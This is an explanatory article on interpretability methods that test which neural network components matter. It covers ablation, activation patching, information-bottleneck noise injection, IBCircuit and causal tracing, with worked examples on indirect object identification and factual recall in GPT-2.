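# Noise injection and ablation as tests of which neural network components matter

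## Components, interventions and what it means to matter

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which internal parts of a trained neural network produce its outputs, and by what steps. Much of it relies on one kind of experiment. A researcher interferes with a part of the network while the network processes an input, then compares the output with that of an undisturbed run. If the output changes, the part presumably played some role in producing the original output.

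The interference takes two broad forms. Noise injection adds random numbers to an internal value or mixes the value with them. Ablation replaces the value with something else (zero, an average, or the value from a different input) to simulate the part's absence. The details of the intervention can change which parts appear important. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) kept the model and task fixed, changed only how they corrupted the prompt, and got different lists of important parts.

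### The transformer as a graph

Most of these experiments concern transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The vectors then pass through a series of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes these layers as sharing a running total, the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result to it, so at any depth the stream is the original embedding plus everything earlier layers have added. The model converts the final vector into one score, a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

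An attention layer contains several attention heads, which move information from one token position to another. An MLP block (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) works on each position separately. The heads in a layer do not depend on one another and their outputs are added together, so a researcher can alter one head without changing the others in that layer. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model that much of this literature studies, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks.

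A component is any part of the network whose output one can alter separately: a head, an MLP block, a single neuron, or a connection between two of these. Its activation is the value, usually a vector, that it produces on a given input. Researchers treat the components as nodes in a graph and the connections as edges. Each node receives the sum of all earlier nodes' outputs, so it has an incoming edge from every earlier node, not only from those in the layer just below. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. Altering an edge is more targeted than altering a node, because it changes the value that one later component receives from an earlier one, while all the others still receive the real value.

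Researchers choose how finely to divide a network into components, as Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. A component can be an attention head or MLP block, a single neuron, or a head at a single token position.

A circuit is a subset of components and edges that researchers claim carries out some task. There is probably more than one such subset for a given task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five models, varying how common the input tokens were. The circuits differed in structure but were largely interchangeable in function. They therefore use "circuit" as an operational term for a sparse subgraph that recovers much of the full model's performance, and they accept that the result depends on the extraction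 method.

### Indirect object identification and how to score it

The usual test task is indirect object identification (IOI). The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task, using sentences generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. A model can solve it by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues traced GPT-2 small's version of this procedure to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Duplicate Token Heads detect the repeated name, S-Inhibition Heads steer later attention away from it, and Name Mover Heads copy the remaining name to the output.

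Over 100,000 examples of the task, GPT-2 small ranked the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time, but gave the indirect object a mean probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model in one run. This figure may be lower than 99.3% because of a stricter score, in which the right name has to rank above every other token rather than just the other name.

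One of the two most common measures is logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. Suppose the logits are 15.00 for "Mary", the right answer, and 11.44 for "John". The difference is 3.56, which is GPT-2 small's average on IOI. Since probabilities are proportional to the exponential of the logits, "Mary" is e^3.56, or about 35, times as probable as "John". If ablating a head lowers only the "Mary" logit, to 14.00, the difference falls to 2.56 and the ratio to about 13. If an intervention lowers both logits by 1, the difference does not change.

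That last property makes logit difference attractive, because a component that only promotes names in general raises both logits and so cancels out of the score. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust logit difference most among the common metrics, partly because contributions to the residual stream add up in logits but not in probabilities. They also warn that it can mislead when the model starts out favouring the wrong answer, because indiscriminate damage to the model pushes the two logits towards equality, which looks like an improvement.

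The other measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares whole output distributions. If P is the full model's distribution over next tokens and Q is the altered model's, the divergence is D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log[P(y)/Q(y)], summed over every token y. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.50 and "John" 0.02, and an ablation reduces these to 0.25 and 0.01, with the lost probability spread over the rest of the vocabulary in the original proportions. The logit difference is unchanged because "Mary" is still 25 times as probable as "John", but the KL divergence is about 0.15 (in natural logarithms). KL divergence can therefore detect damage that logit difference misses, but it also registers changes unrelated to the task.

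### Four questions in one

Asking whether a component matters combines several questions. The component may be necessary, meaning that the behaviour suffers without it. It may be sufficient, usually together with other components, meaning that the behaviour survives when everything else is removed. Its activation may also carry information about the input, which the rest of the network may or may not use.

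Heimersheim and Nanda use two toy circuits to separate necessity from sufficiency. In the first, the output is correct only if components A and B both work. Breaking either one breaks the output, so both are necessary, but repairing only one in a broken run does not restore the output. In the second, the output is correct if either A or B works. Breaking A alone has no effect because B still works, while repairing A alone in a broken run restores the output. An experimenter who removes components one at a time will therefore miss both A and B in the second circuit.

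Real networks contain something close to the second circuit. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the Name Mover Heads together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they named Backup Name Mover Heads, took over the copying. The network uses the Name Mover Heads for most of the copying in an undisturbed run, even though it performs almost as well without them.

An activation can carry information that the network does not use for a given task. The embedding of "store" carries the place where Mary and John went, but the choice between the two names does not depend on it. Researchers can show that an activation contains information by reading it out, but they have to intervene to show that later components respond to it. Wang and colleagues intervened on the S-Inhibition Heads, whose output contains both the identity of the repeated name and the position where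 it first appeared. They replaced the heads' output with output from sentences modified to scramble or reverse one of these clues. Scrambling the name's identity reduced the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Reversing the position reduced it to −0.99, so the model preferred the wrong name. The network uses both clues, and position has the larger effect.

Negative results also need careful interpretation. In *Restricting the Flow*, Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020) add noise inside image classifiers and measure how much information still gets through. If the classification stays the same when no information gets through from a region, that region is not necessary. But they note that the network may still use the region without the noise.

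If performance drops when a component's activation is replaced, that does not prove the model was using the component. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways the replacement can hurt performance. Deletion removes information that later components needed. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so that the model treats the input as a different one or ends up with a mix of signals that never occurred in training. Only deletion bears on the component's importance, but the measured drop in performance includes both effects.

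### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

For whole circuits, Wang and colleagues set out three criteria that later work has largely adopted. They run the circuit C alone by knocking out every node of the full model M that is outside it. F(C) is then the average logit difference over IOI sentences, and for the full model F(M) = 3.56.

A circuit C is faithful to the model M if the difference between their scores, |F(M) − F(C)|, is small. For the 26-head circuit the difference was 0.46, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's score. People also use "faithful" more loosely for an explanation that matches what the model actually does, which is a stronger claim than saying the scores are close.

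A circuit can pass this test and still omit relevant components. Suppose that a model contains two identical subcircuits, C₁ and C₂, and that either one is enough to perform the task. C₁ alone is perfectly faithful, but it fails the completeness criterion, which requires the circuit and the model to behave similarly when the same components are knocked out. Formally, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every subset K of the circuit, where ∖K means "with K knocked out". If K is all of C₁, the circuit has nothing left but the model can still use C₂, so the difference is large.

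Wang and colleagues could not test every subset of the 26 heads in their circuit, so they tested a sample. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small discrepancies. The circuit failed the hardest version of the test, a greedy search for bad cases, which found subsets with a discrepancy of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

The minimality criterion requires that a circuit contain no unnecessary nodes. For every node v in the circuit, there must be a set K of other circuit nodes for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large, meaning that removing v has a large effect once K has been removed. The criterion allows for removing K first because nodes can be redundant. In the two-subcircuit model, removing a node of C₁ from the combined circuit changes nothing unless C₂ has already been removed. Every head in the IOI circuit met the criterion, though the threshold was low,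 requiring an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference.

To test a circuit, Hanna and colleagues run the model on a clean prompt, replace the value of every edge outside the circuit with its value from a corrupted prompt, and report (m − b′)/(b − b′), where m is the circuit's score and b and b′ are the full model's scores on clean and corrupted prompts. A result of 1 means full recovery and 0 means none. Many studies instead leave intact all the outgoing edges of any component in the circuit, including edges that the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

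All of these scores also depend on how researchers choose to "knock out" a component, since the term has no fixed meaning. Wang and colleagues replaced activations with averages, while Hanna and colleagues replaced them with values from another prompt.

### The interventions

Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement value is statistically independent of the current input, and partial if it may depend on that input. In the table, A(x) is the component's activation on input x, X′ is an independent random input from the task distribution, and ε is Gaussian noise. The counterfactual partner π(x) is a prompt similar to x but without the feature that the task depends on.

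| Intervention | What takes the place of A(x) | Total or partial |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Total |
| Mean ablation | E[A(X′)], the average over a stated set of inputs | Total |
| Optimal ablation | the constant a that minimises the expected loss between altered and full model | Total |
| Resample ablation | A(X′) | Total |
| Counterfactual patching | A(π(x)) | Partial |
| Counterfactual mean ablation | E[A(π(X′))] | Total |
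| Additive noise | A(x) + ε | Partial |
| Noise mixing | λA(x) + (1 − λ)ε, with λ between 0 and 1 | Partial, unless λ = 0 |

The distinction is less clear in practice. Wang and colleagues took their averages from sentences with three unrelated names, which makes theirs a counterfactual mean. But they averaged within each template to keep the grammar constant, so the replacement still contains information about which template the current sentence follows. By the strict definition, that is partial ablation. This is not necessarily a defect, because keeping the grammar intact isolates the names, which were the subject of the experiment.

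The word "noising" is often confusing. In the patching literature, including Heimersheim and Nanda, it means running the model on a clean prompt while inserting activations from a corrupted prompt, to see what breaks. "Denoising" means inserting clean activations into a corrupted run to see what recovers. Unlike noise injection, which uses random numbers, neither method needs random noise, since the corrupted prompt may be an ordinary sentence with one name changed. "Counterfactual patching" is the clearer name for inserting values from a matched prompt, and "resample ablation" for inserting values from a random one.

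The noise can be added in two places, and Kevin Meng and colleagues added it at the input. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), they added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the words naming a subject, with three times the standard deviation of token embeddings. This tended to stop the model from recalling the relevant fact. They then restored clean internal states at one place at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) still uses this method, with the same scale of noise, on models that route tokens among many expert subnetworks. It scores a layer by how much logit difference is recovered by restoring the layer's clean output.

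The noise can also go into the component under test. Schulz and colleagues mix it into an intermediate layer of an image classifier, and *IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu and colleagues, 2025) mixes it into the heads or edges of a language model. Both use an information-bottleneck objective to learn how much noise each part can tolerate. The component's score then depends on how much the output degrades when the component's own signal weakens, whereas with noise at the input, the score depends on how well the component repairs damage done elsewhere.

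## The case for noise that limits information inside the network

Noise injection removes a component's signal gradually, whereas ablation removes it all at once. Researchers mix random noise into the activations and use an optimiser to find the noisiest version of the network that still gives the right output. The components that stay nearly free of noise are the ones that matter, and researchers can measure in bits how much signal gets through each one.

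A trained network is usually deterministic, so the same input always gives the same activations. Each activation is a real number that could in principle encode the input to unlimited precision. In *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, Murphy (2026) argues that this makes it hard to give information inside the network an operational meaning, and that one has to introduce randomness before one can measure or restrict that information. Later layers cannot respond reliably to differences much smaller than the noise, so the amount of information that gets through is finite.

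The other arguments are practical. Bian and colleagues object that patching experiments intervene on components one at a time, even though a circuit works as a whole. Testing components separately misses both halves of a redundant pair, as in the toy circuit where either A or B is enough. An optimiser that adjusts the noise on A and B together keeps at least one of them, because losing both would ruin the output, but it may keep only one even if the model uses both. Bian and colleagues also want to avoid designing corrupted prompts. Counterfactual patching needs a new kind of corrupted prompt for every task, whereas noise injection needs only the mean and variance of each activation, which can be measured on ordinary runs.

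### Mixing the signal with noise

Schulz and colleagues developed the idea for image classifiers. They used an objective that Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek described in 2000 for compressing a variable X into a new variable Z that still predicts a target Y. The compression should maximise I[Y;Z] − βI[X;Z], where I is mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning the other. Mutual information is zero when the two variables are independent. The constant β sets how heavily the objective penalises each bit of information that Z keeps about X.

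To apply this to a trained classifier, Schulz and colleagues leave its weights alone and choose one intermediate layer. If R is that layer's activation, they replace it with

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε,

where ε is Gaussian noise with the same mean μ and variance σ² as R. They estimate μ and σ² from data, feature by feature. Each entry of the layer has its own λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the entry passes through untouched, and at λ = 0 the next layer receives nothing but noise.

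R is multiplied by λ because the later layers were trained on inputs of a certain scale. Simply adding noise would raise the variance of those inputs, so the signal has to shrink as the noise grows. The variance of Z exactly matches that of R only when λ is 0 or 1. At λ = 0.5, signal and noise each contribute a quarter of σ², so Z has half the variance of R. Whether the later layers can process such a mixture as a normal activation is disputed.

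The optimiser adjusts the λ values to minimise

L = L_CE + βL_I.

L_CE is the cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the target class a low probability. It stands in for I[Y;Z] because minimising it raises a lower bound on that quantity (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*). L_I estimates I[R;Z], the information that the noisy layer still carries about the clean one.

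### Why the estimate errs upwards

The exact quantity is

I[R;Z] = E_R[D(P(Z|R) ‖ P(Z))],

where D is the KL divergence. For each possible activation R, one compares the distribution of Z given that R with the distribution of Z overall, then averages over R. The first distribution is easy to write down, since for a known R the only randomness left is the noise. It is a Gaussian with mean λR + (1 − λ)μ and standard deviation (1 − λ)σ. The overall distribution P(Z) is intractable, because it would require an integral over every activation the layer can produce.

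Schulz and colleagues put a simple stand-in in its place: Q(Z), a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ² that treats all entries of the layer as independent. Multiplying and dividing by q(z) inside the logarithm splits the exact expression in two:

I[R;Z] = E_R[D(P(Z|R) ‖ Q(Z))] − D(P(Z) ‖ Q(Z)).

The first term, L_I, is an upper bound on the mutual information because the second term, which is subtracted from it, is a KL divergence and so is never negative. L_I exceeds the mutual information by exactly this second term, which measures how much Q differs from the true P(Z).

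That gap can be large. Q treats channels as independent, so if two channels carry the same signal, L_I counts it twice. Zhang and colleagues found that the overestimate grows towards the input. They moved the bottleneck to progressively earlier layers of VGG-16, an image classifier, using a picture of a broom. In the earliest layer, the information spread almost evenly over the image and the broom faded, because the inflated penalty led the optimiser to add too much noise to predictive features.

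The method's estimates in bits are upper bounds, and two upper bounds may not rank the true quantities correctly if the bounds exceed those quantities by different amounts. This weakens Schulz and colleagues' case for bits as an absolute scale for comparing regions, inputs and models. Comparing regions within one layer is probably safe enough, but comparing layers or whole models is riskier.

### A worked example in bits

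Both distributions in L_I are Gaussian, so the divergence for a single entry has a closed form:

D = −ln(1 − λ) + ½[(1 − λ)² + λ²(R − μ)²/σ² − 1].

The result is in natural units (nats), and dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits. For an activation one standard deviation from its mean, (R − μ)²/σ² = 1. At λ = 0.5 the formula gives 0.693 + ½(0.25 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.443 nats, or about 0.64 bits. At λ = 0.9 it gives 2.303 + ½(0.01 + 0.81 − 1) = 2.213 nats, or about 3.2 bits. The table adds a few other cases.

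| λ | R at its mean | R one standard deviation away | R three standard deviations away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 2.08 |
| 0.9 | 2.61 | 3.19 | 7.87 |
| 0.99 | 5.92 | 6.63 | 12.29 |

The scores grow without limit as λ approaches 1, which illustrates Murphy's point about deterministic networks numerically. An activation exactly at its mean still scores above zero, because it carries the information that the value is not unusual to later layers. The score depends on the input as well as on λ, so with the same amount of noise, a rare activation scores higher than a typical one.

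### Tests on image classifiers

Schulz and colleagues built two versions. The Per-Sample Bottleneck fits a new set of λ values to each image. It starts with λ at about 0.993, so almost everything gets through, and runs ten optimisation steps, each using ten differently noised copies of the image. Summing the bits over the channels at each location and enlarging the result to the image's size gives a heatmap. In one example, monkeys' faces receive up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree receives close to none. The Readout Bottleneck instead trains a second network on the whole training set to predict the λ values from the classifier's activations.

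They compared both with ten other attribution methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, standard classifiers in 2020. The degradation test cuts the image into tiles and replaces them with a constant, once starting from the highest-scored tile and once from the lowest. With a good heatmap, the classifier fails early in the first case and late in the second, and the score is the area between the two curves. The other test measures what share of the top-scored pixels fall inside a human-drawn box around the object.

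| Test | Per-Sample Bottleneck (β = 10/k) | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, degradation, 8×8 tiles | 0.572 | 0.565 |
| ResNet-50, degradation, 14×14 tiles | 0.571 | 0.577 |
| VGG-16, degradation, 8×8 tiles | 0.582 | 0.555 |
| VGG-16, degradation, 14×14 tiles | 0.585 | 0.576 |
| ResNet-50, box | 0.620 | 0.468 |
| VGG-16, box | 0.593 | 0.441 |

The method loses only one comparison, to the gradient-based GuidedGrad-CAM. Its margins on the degradation test are small, and Schulz and colleagues tuned their own settings on the degradation score while running the other methods with their published settings. Its lead on the box test is much larger, but that test assumes that the classifier relies on the object. Schulz and colleagues describe a heatmap that marks the rails instead of the locomotive, which could be correct if the network recognises trains by their tracks.

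On a third check, the method did better than some established ones. Replacing the final layer's weights with random ones changed the method's heatmaps substantially, as it should if they depend on what the network has learned. The heatmaps of two older methods, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation, stayed similar even after much of the network had been randomized.

### From pixels to tokens

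Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, applied the method to BERT, an early transformer for text, without changing the mathematics. They placed the bottleneck after one layer at a time, fitted it to each text separately, and scored each token by adding up the information over its features. To test the scores, they deleted the highest-scoring 11% of tokens and measured how far the probability of the target class fell in the model without the bottleneck. They compared the method with integrated gradients, which accumulates gradients along a path to the input, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near the input.

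| Dataset | Bottleneck | Integrated gradients | LIME | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.229 | 0.090 | 0.038 | 0.011 |
| MNLI matched (inference) | 0.374 | 0.226 | 0.244 | 0.106 |
| MNLI mismatched | 0.367 | 0.233 | 0.260 | 0.106 |
| AG News (topics) | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.008 |
| RTE (inference) | 0.059 | 0.043 | 0.014 | 0.012 |

The bottleneck performs clearly better than the other methods on film reviews and MNLI, but worse on AG News. RTE had only 277 examples. The comparison also favours the bottleneck somewhat, because memory limits meant Jiang and colleagues ran integrated gradients with only 10 steps and LIME with only 100 samples.

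The scores depended on the bottleneck's position and on β, the weight of the penalty on information. On film reviews, layers 1, 8 and 9 out of 12 worked best. With β at 10⁻⁶ or below, the ranking of tokens did about as well as one taken from the raw activations, so the noise was contributing almost nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, list this sensitivity to β as a general weakness of the approach. They also list variation between runs, which occurs because the optimiser works with random noise and can settle in different local optima.

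### What a score of zero guarantees

Schulz and colleagues say their method guarantees that regions with a score of zero are not necessary for the decision, which most attribution methods cannot do. The guarantee follows from the formula for D, which is zero only when λ = 0 and the later layers receive only noise from the region. It covers all the zero-scored regions together, unlike the results of one-by-one ablations, because noise replaces all of those regions at the same time.

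The guarantee from a low score holds only if the network still classifies images correctly with the noise added. In a test on ResNet-50 with β = 100/k, the network's first choice was correct for 42.7% of images, down from 76.0%, so a low score at that setting guarantees very little.

It also requires a score of zero, but real scores only come close because Schulz and colleagues compute λ with a sigmoid function, which never reaches 0. The layer they used in ResNet-50 has about 400,000 entries. If each entry let through 0.001 bits, the total would be about 400 bits, while identifying one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes takes only about 10. These are upper bounds, so the true amount may be far smaller, but scores close to zero everywhere do not by themselves show that no information got through.

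The Per-Sample Bottleneck can also explain a decision that the undisturbed network did not make. At β = 10/k, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.0% to 98.4%, so this happened in roughly a fifth of the images. Schulz and colleagues explain that it had learned to suppress negative evidence, meaning features that counted against the target class. It can do this because the optimiser is given the target and fits the noise to each image. The Readout Bottleneck sets its noise without being given the target, and accuracy with it fell to 66.0% at the same β. A region can score zero in the Per-Sample heatmap because the network ignores it or because the network treats it as evidence against the target, and the heatmap does not distinguish the two cases. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the KL divergence, which is never negative and so cannot mark evidence as harmful.

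An objective of this kind also produces an explanation even when there is nothing to explain. Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026), in *TIB*, study bottlenecks on models that match images with captions. If the caption does not describe the image, the standard objective still rewards any accidental correlation between the two, so the heatmap still highlights something. Their revised objective estimates how reliable each pair is and puts less weight on fitting pairs that seem poorly matched.

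The guarantee also applies only to the chosen layer. Each location in a hidden layer already mixes information from many pixels, so enlarging the layer's scores to the size of the image only approximates each pixel's importance. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers*, applied the original method to different layers of one vision transformer and got different explanations of the same decision. For one image, an early layer highlighted a barrel and two later ones highlighted parts of the wheels. No single layer consistently gave the best explanation across images. The researchers therefore share one set of λ values across several layers, so that they discard only information that is unnecessary at all of those layers.

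Schulz and colleagues caution that the network may still use a zero-scored region without added noise. This could happen in an image with several copies of an object. One copy is enough for the classification, so the bottleneck may discard the others, even though the network may well use all of them when there is no noise. Someone looking at the heatmap will probably still read a score of zero as "not used".

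Murphy takes the same concern further, arguing that a bottleneck added after training tests the model under disturbances it never met in training. Murphy therefore trains the model with the noise in place. In a small vision transformer with 36 attention heads, each head writes to the residual stream through its own bottleneck from the start of training, so noise is the normal condition and the objection no longer applies. Without any attention the model classified 69.2% of images correctly, and the ordinary version reached 78.2%. Letting through about one nat (1.44 bits) for every ten image patches raised accuracy one or two percentage points above the level without attention. This method explains a new model but reveals little about one that somebody else has already trained.

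### IBCircuit: noise gates on heads and edges

The methods so far score pixels and tokens. IBCircuit, from Bian and colleagues, scores the components of a language model and so produces a circuit. In the node version, each attention head i has one gate λᵢ, and its activation hᵢ becomes λᵢhᵢ + (1 − λᵢ)εᵢ, where the noise εᵢ matches the mean and variance of the head's activation over a batch of prompts. In the edge version, each connection from component j to component i has its own gate λⱼᵢ. Component i receives the sum of λⱼᵢhⱼ + (1 − λⱼᵢ)εⱼ over all the components j that feed into it, so a head's activation can reach one later component intact and be replaced by noise for another.

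Two design choices avoid the trouble with targets. The gates are the same for every prompt in the task, so they cannot adapt to the answer on a particular prompt. And the optimiser tries to match the original model's output distribution, with no reference to the correct answer. The loss is

average D(y ‖ y_C) + β × (information penalty),

where y is the full model's output and y_C the output with noise. The first term comes from a lower bound on I(Y;C), the information that the circuit carries about the output: I(Y;C) is at least −D(y ‖ y_C) − H(y), averaged over prompts. The entropy H(y) does not change, because the original model does not change, so minimising the divergence raises the bound. If the full model makes a mistake, the circuit should make it as well.

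The printed formula for the information penalty is wrong. The main text gives −(log A)/n + (A² + B² − 1)/(2n), where n is the number of components and A = −Σ(1 − λᵢ). Any noise makes A negative, so log A is not a real number. The appendix first derives the correct expression for each component, which matches the formula for D in the worked example above, and averages it. It then introduces the error by replacing a sum of logarithms with the logarithm of a sum, and sums of squares with squares of sums. Removing the minus sign from A does not fix this. For two components at their means with λ = 0.5, the correct average is 0.32 nats, but the formula without the minus sign gives zero.

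The experiments fit the correct, per-component formula better than the collapsed one. Bian and colleagues report that a heavier penalty lowers the average λ, as it should. In the collapsed formula, the terms in A are smallest when the noise weights 1 − λᵢ add up to 1 over the whole model, which would mean almost no noise across GPT-2 small's 144 heads. So the mistake is probably in the notation, but anyone reimplementing the method should start from the per-component formula.

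After training, Bian and colleagues choose a circuit size and keep the heads or edges with the highest gate values. This step discards the gradations that were the reason for using noise. A head with λ = 0.6 may be kept whole while one with λ = 0.5 is removed entirely, although the optimiser never tested either head in that state.

The method is also likely to miss components whose output barely varies across the batch. Suppose a head produces nearly the same output on every prompt, perhaps a signal that the next word should be a name. Its variance is close to zero, so the "noise" that replaces its output is nearly identical to the output itself. The optimiser can then set the head's gate to 0 without hurting the model's measured performance, even if the model would fail without the head. The choice of batch therefore helps determine which information counts, as the choice of corrupted prompt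 does in other methods.

### How the circuits performed

Bian and colleagues tested IBCircuit on IOI and Greater-Than. In Greater-Than, the model is given "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 41. The score is the total probability of the valid endings minus that of the invalid ones. They mainly compared IBCircuit with ACDC, an automated method from Conmy and colleagues that works backwards through the graph and prunes edges whose removal has little effect.

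The first experiment tested whether the methods recover the attention heads that earlier researchers had identified largely by hand. IBCircuit did better than ACDC and two other methods on IOI, but worse than ACDC on Greater-Than. Bian and colleagues suggest that Greater-Than is harder for their method because it has many right answers. They may be right, but the loss compares whole output distributions and does not obviously need a single right answer. Agreement with a published circuit is also a rough standard, since the published circuits may be incomplete.

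The second experiment measured how well circuits of various sizes perform. The results for nodes were mixed:

- On IOI, IBCircuit reached a higher logit difference than its rivals with small circuits. Above 90 heads it fell behind them, with a logit difference of around 4.
- On Greater-Than, it roughly matched ACDC with more than 70 heads and did worse with fewer.

A faithful circuit matches the full model, whose logit difference averaged 3.56 on Wang and colleagues' prompts, so a circuit that exceeds the model's value is also in error. Bian and colleagues instead treat a larger logit difference as better throughout. Above 90 heads, their method produces a smaller logit difference than the others, but this may not be a defect. The KL divergence is more informative here, and on IOI it fell as the circuits grew.

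The results were better for edges. IBCircuit beat both ACDC and edge attribution patching (EAP), a fast gradient-based approximation, on both tasks. On Greater-Than, its score stayed above 50% and its KL divergence below 0.15 even with very few edges. The largest test used GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 2,235,025 edges. With 30,000 to 70,000 edges left (about 1.3% to 3.1%), IBCircuit had a higher logit difference on IOI than EAP. Bian and colleagues also compared it with EAP-IG, the refinement by Hanna and colleagues, but don't claim that IBCircuit beat it. The test shows that IBCircuit runs on a model ten times the size of GPT-2 small, though GPT-2 XL is still tiny by current standards.

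Bian and colleagues tested how much each term of the loss contributes by removing the terms one at a time and again trying to recover the IOI heads. The method did far worse without the term for divergence from the original output, but only slightly worse without the information penalty. On Greater-Than, they replaced the information penalty with one from an earlier method, subnetwork probing, which penalizes the probability that a gate is open. This variant performed comparably only in circuits of fewer than 20 heads. The information penalty therefore seems to be a better way to make a circuit small, but matching the original output accounts for most of the method's success.

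They also compared their gates with hard-concrete masks, whose values can be exactly 0 or 1. This is the most direct test of whether gradual noise is better than something closer to a switch, but they contradict themselves about the result. In one sentence they say that hard-concrete masks score better on Greater-Than except in circuits of fewer than about 45 heads, but in the conclusion they say that noise gates win in the larger circuits. In between, they dismiss very small circuits as too damaged to matter, which makes sense only if those were the circuits where the masks did well. So they probably meant that noise gates win above about 45 heads. Even then, the result covers only one task on one small model.

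Bian and colleagues compute these performance scores without adding noise to the network. Instead, they patch every head outside the circuit with activations from randomly chosen corrupted prompts. For IOI they replace both names with arbitrary ones, and for Greater-Than they change the last two digits of the starting year to 01. The method can thus find a circuit without hand-made corrupted prompts, but the evidence that the circuit is good still depends on them. In one way this makes the results more convincing, because the circuit was selected under noise and still performed well under an intervention that wasn't used in training. But the scores only show how the circuit performs under patching, and they don't take into account the bits that distinguish this approach.

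## The case for adding noise to the input and restoring components

Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. The method adds noise to the input embeddings and then restores clean internal states. It doesn't need a second prompt, whereas Bian and colleagues still needed corrupted prompts to test their circuits.

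### Three runs of one prompt

Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the researcher feeds in the prompt and saves every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"), with three times the standard deviation of token embeddings, and leaves the other words alone.
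3. In the restored run, the researcher repeats the corrupted run but overwrites one state, at one token and one layer, with its value from the clean run. The later layers then run normally.

The total effect of the noise is the probability of "Seattle" in the clean run minus its probability in the corrupted run. The indirect effect of a state is the probability of "Seattle" when that state is restored minus its probability in the corrupted run. Meng and colleagues averaged both effects over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL gets right, with ten draws of noise for each. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%, a total effect of about 18.5 percentage points.

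Restoring the residual stream had a strong effect in two places. One was the last token of the prompt in the final layers, which is unsurprising because the model computes its answer from that token's final state. The other was the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where restoring a single state at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of what the noise had removed.

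They restored MLP and attention outputs separately to compare their effects. Restoring a single layer's output did almost nothing, so they restored ten adjacent layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention. They also tried restoring an early state while holding the MLP blocks at that token to their corrupted values. The lowest layers lost their effect, while the higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding attention fixed instead produced no such pattern. They concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve the fact when the model reaches the end of the subject's name.

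These are averages, and results vary between individual facts. For the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", and restoring states at "Electric" had little effect.

### What a restored answer shows

If restoring a state brings "Seattle" back, that state contains enough about the Space Needle for the later layers to produce the answer, even with the other states still corrupted. This is evidence that the state is sufficient, but it doesn't show that the state is necessary, since another might have served as well, or that the fact is stored there. Restoring all the noised embeddings would bring the answer back completely, because the run would be identical to the clean one, but that wouldn't show that the embeddings store the location of every landmark. So the test with the frozen MLP blocks matters more to the argument than the peak itself.

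The measured effect of restoring a state also includes the contribution of earlier components. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and promotes "Prize". When both words are corrupted, restoring the neuron's output restores the answer, but restoring the head's output does not, because "Peace" is still corrupted. Restoring one component at a time is therefore better for finding a point the information passes through than for finding the whole route.

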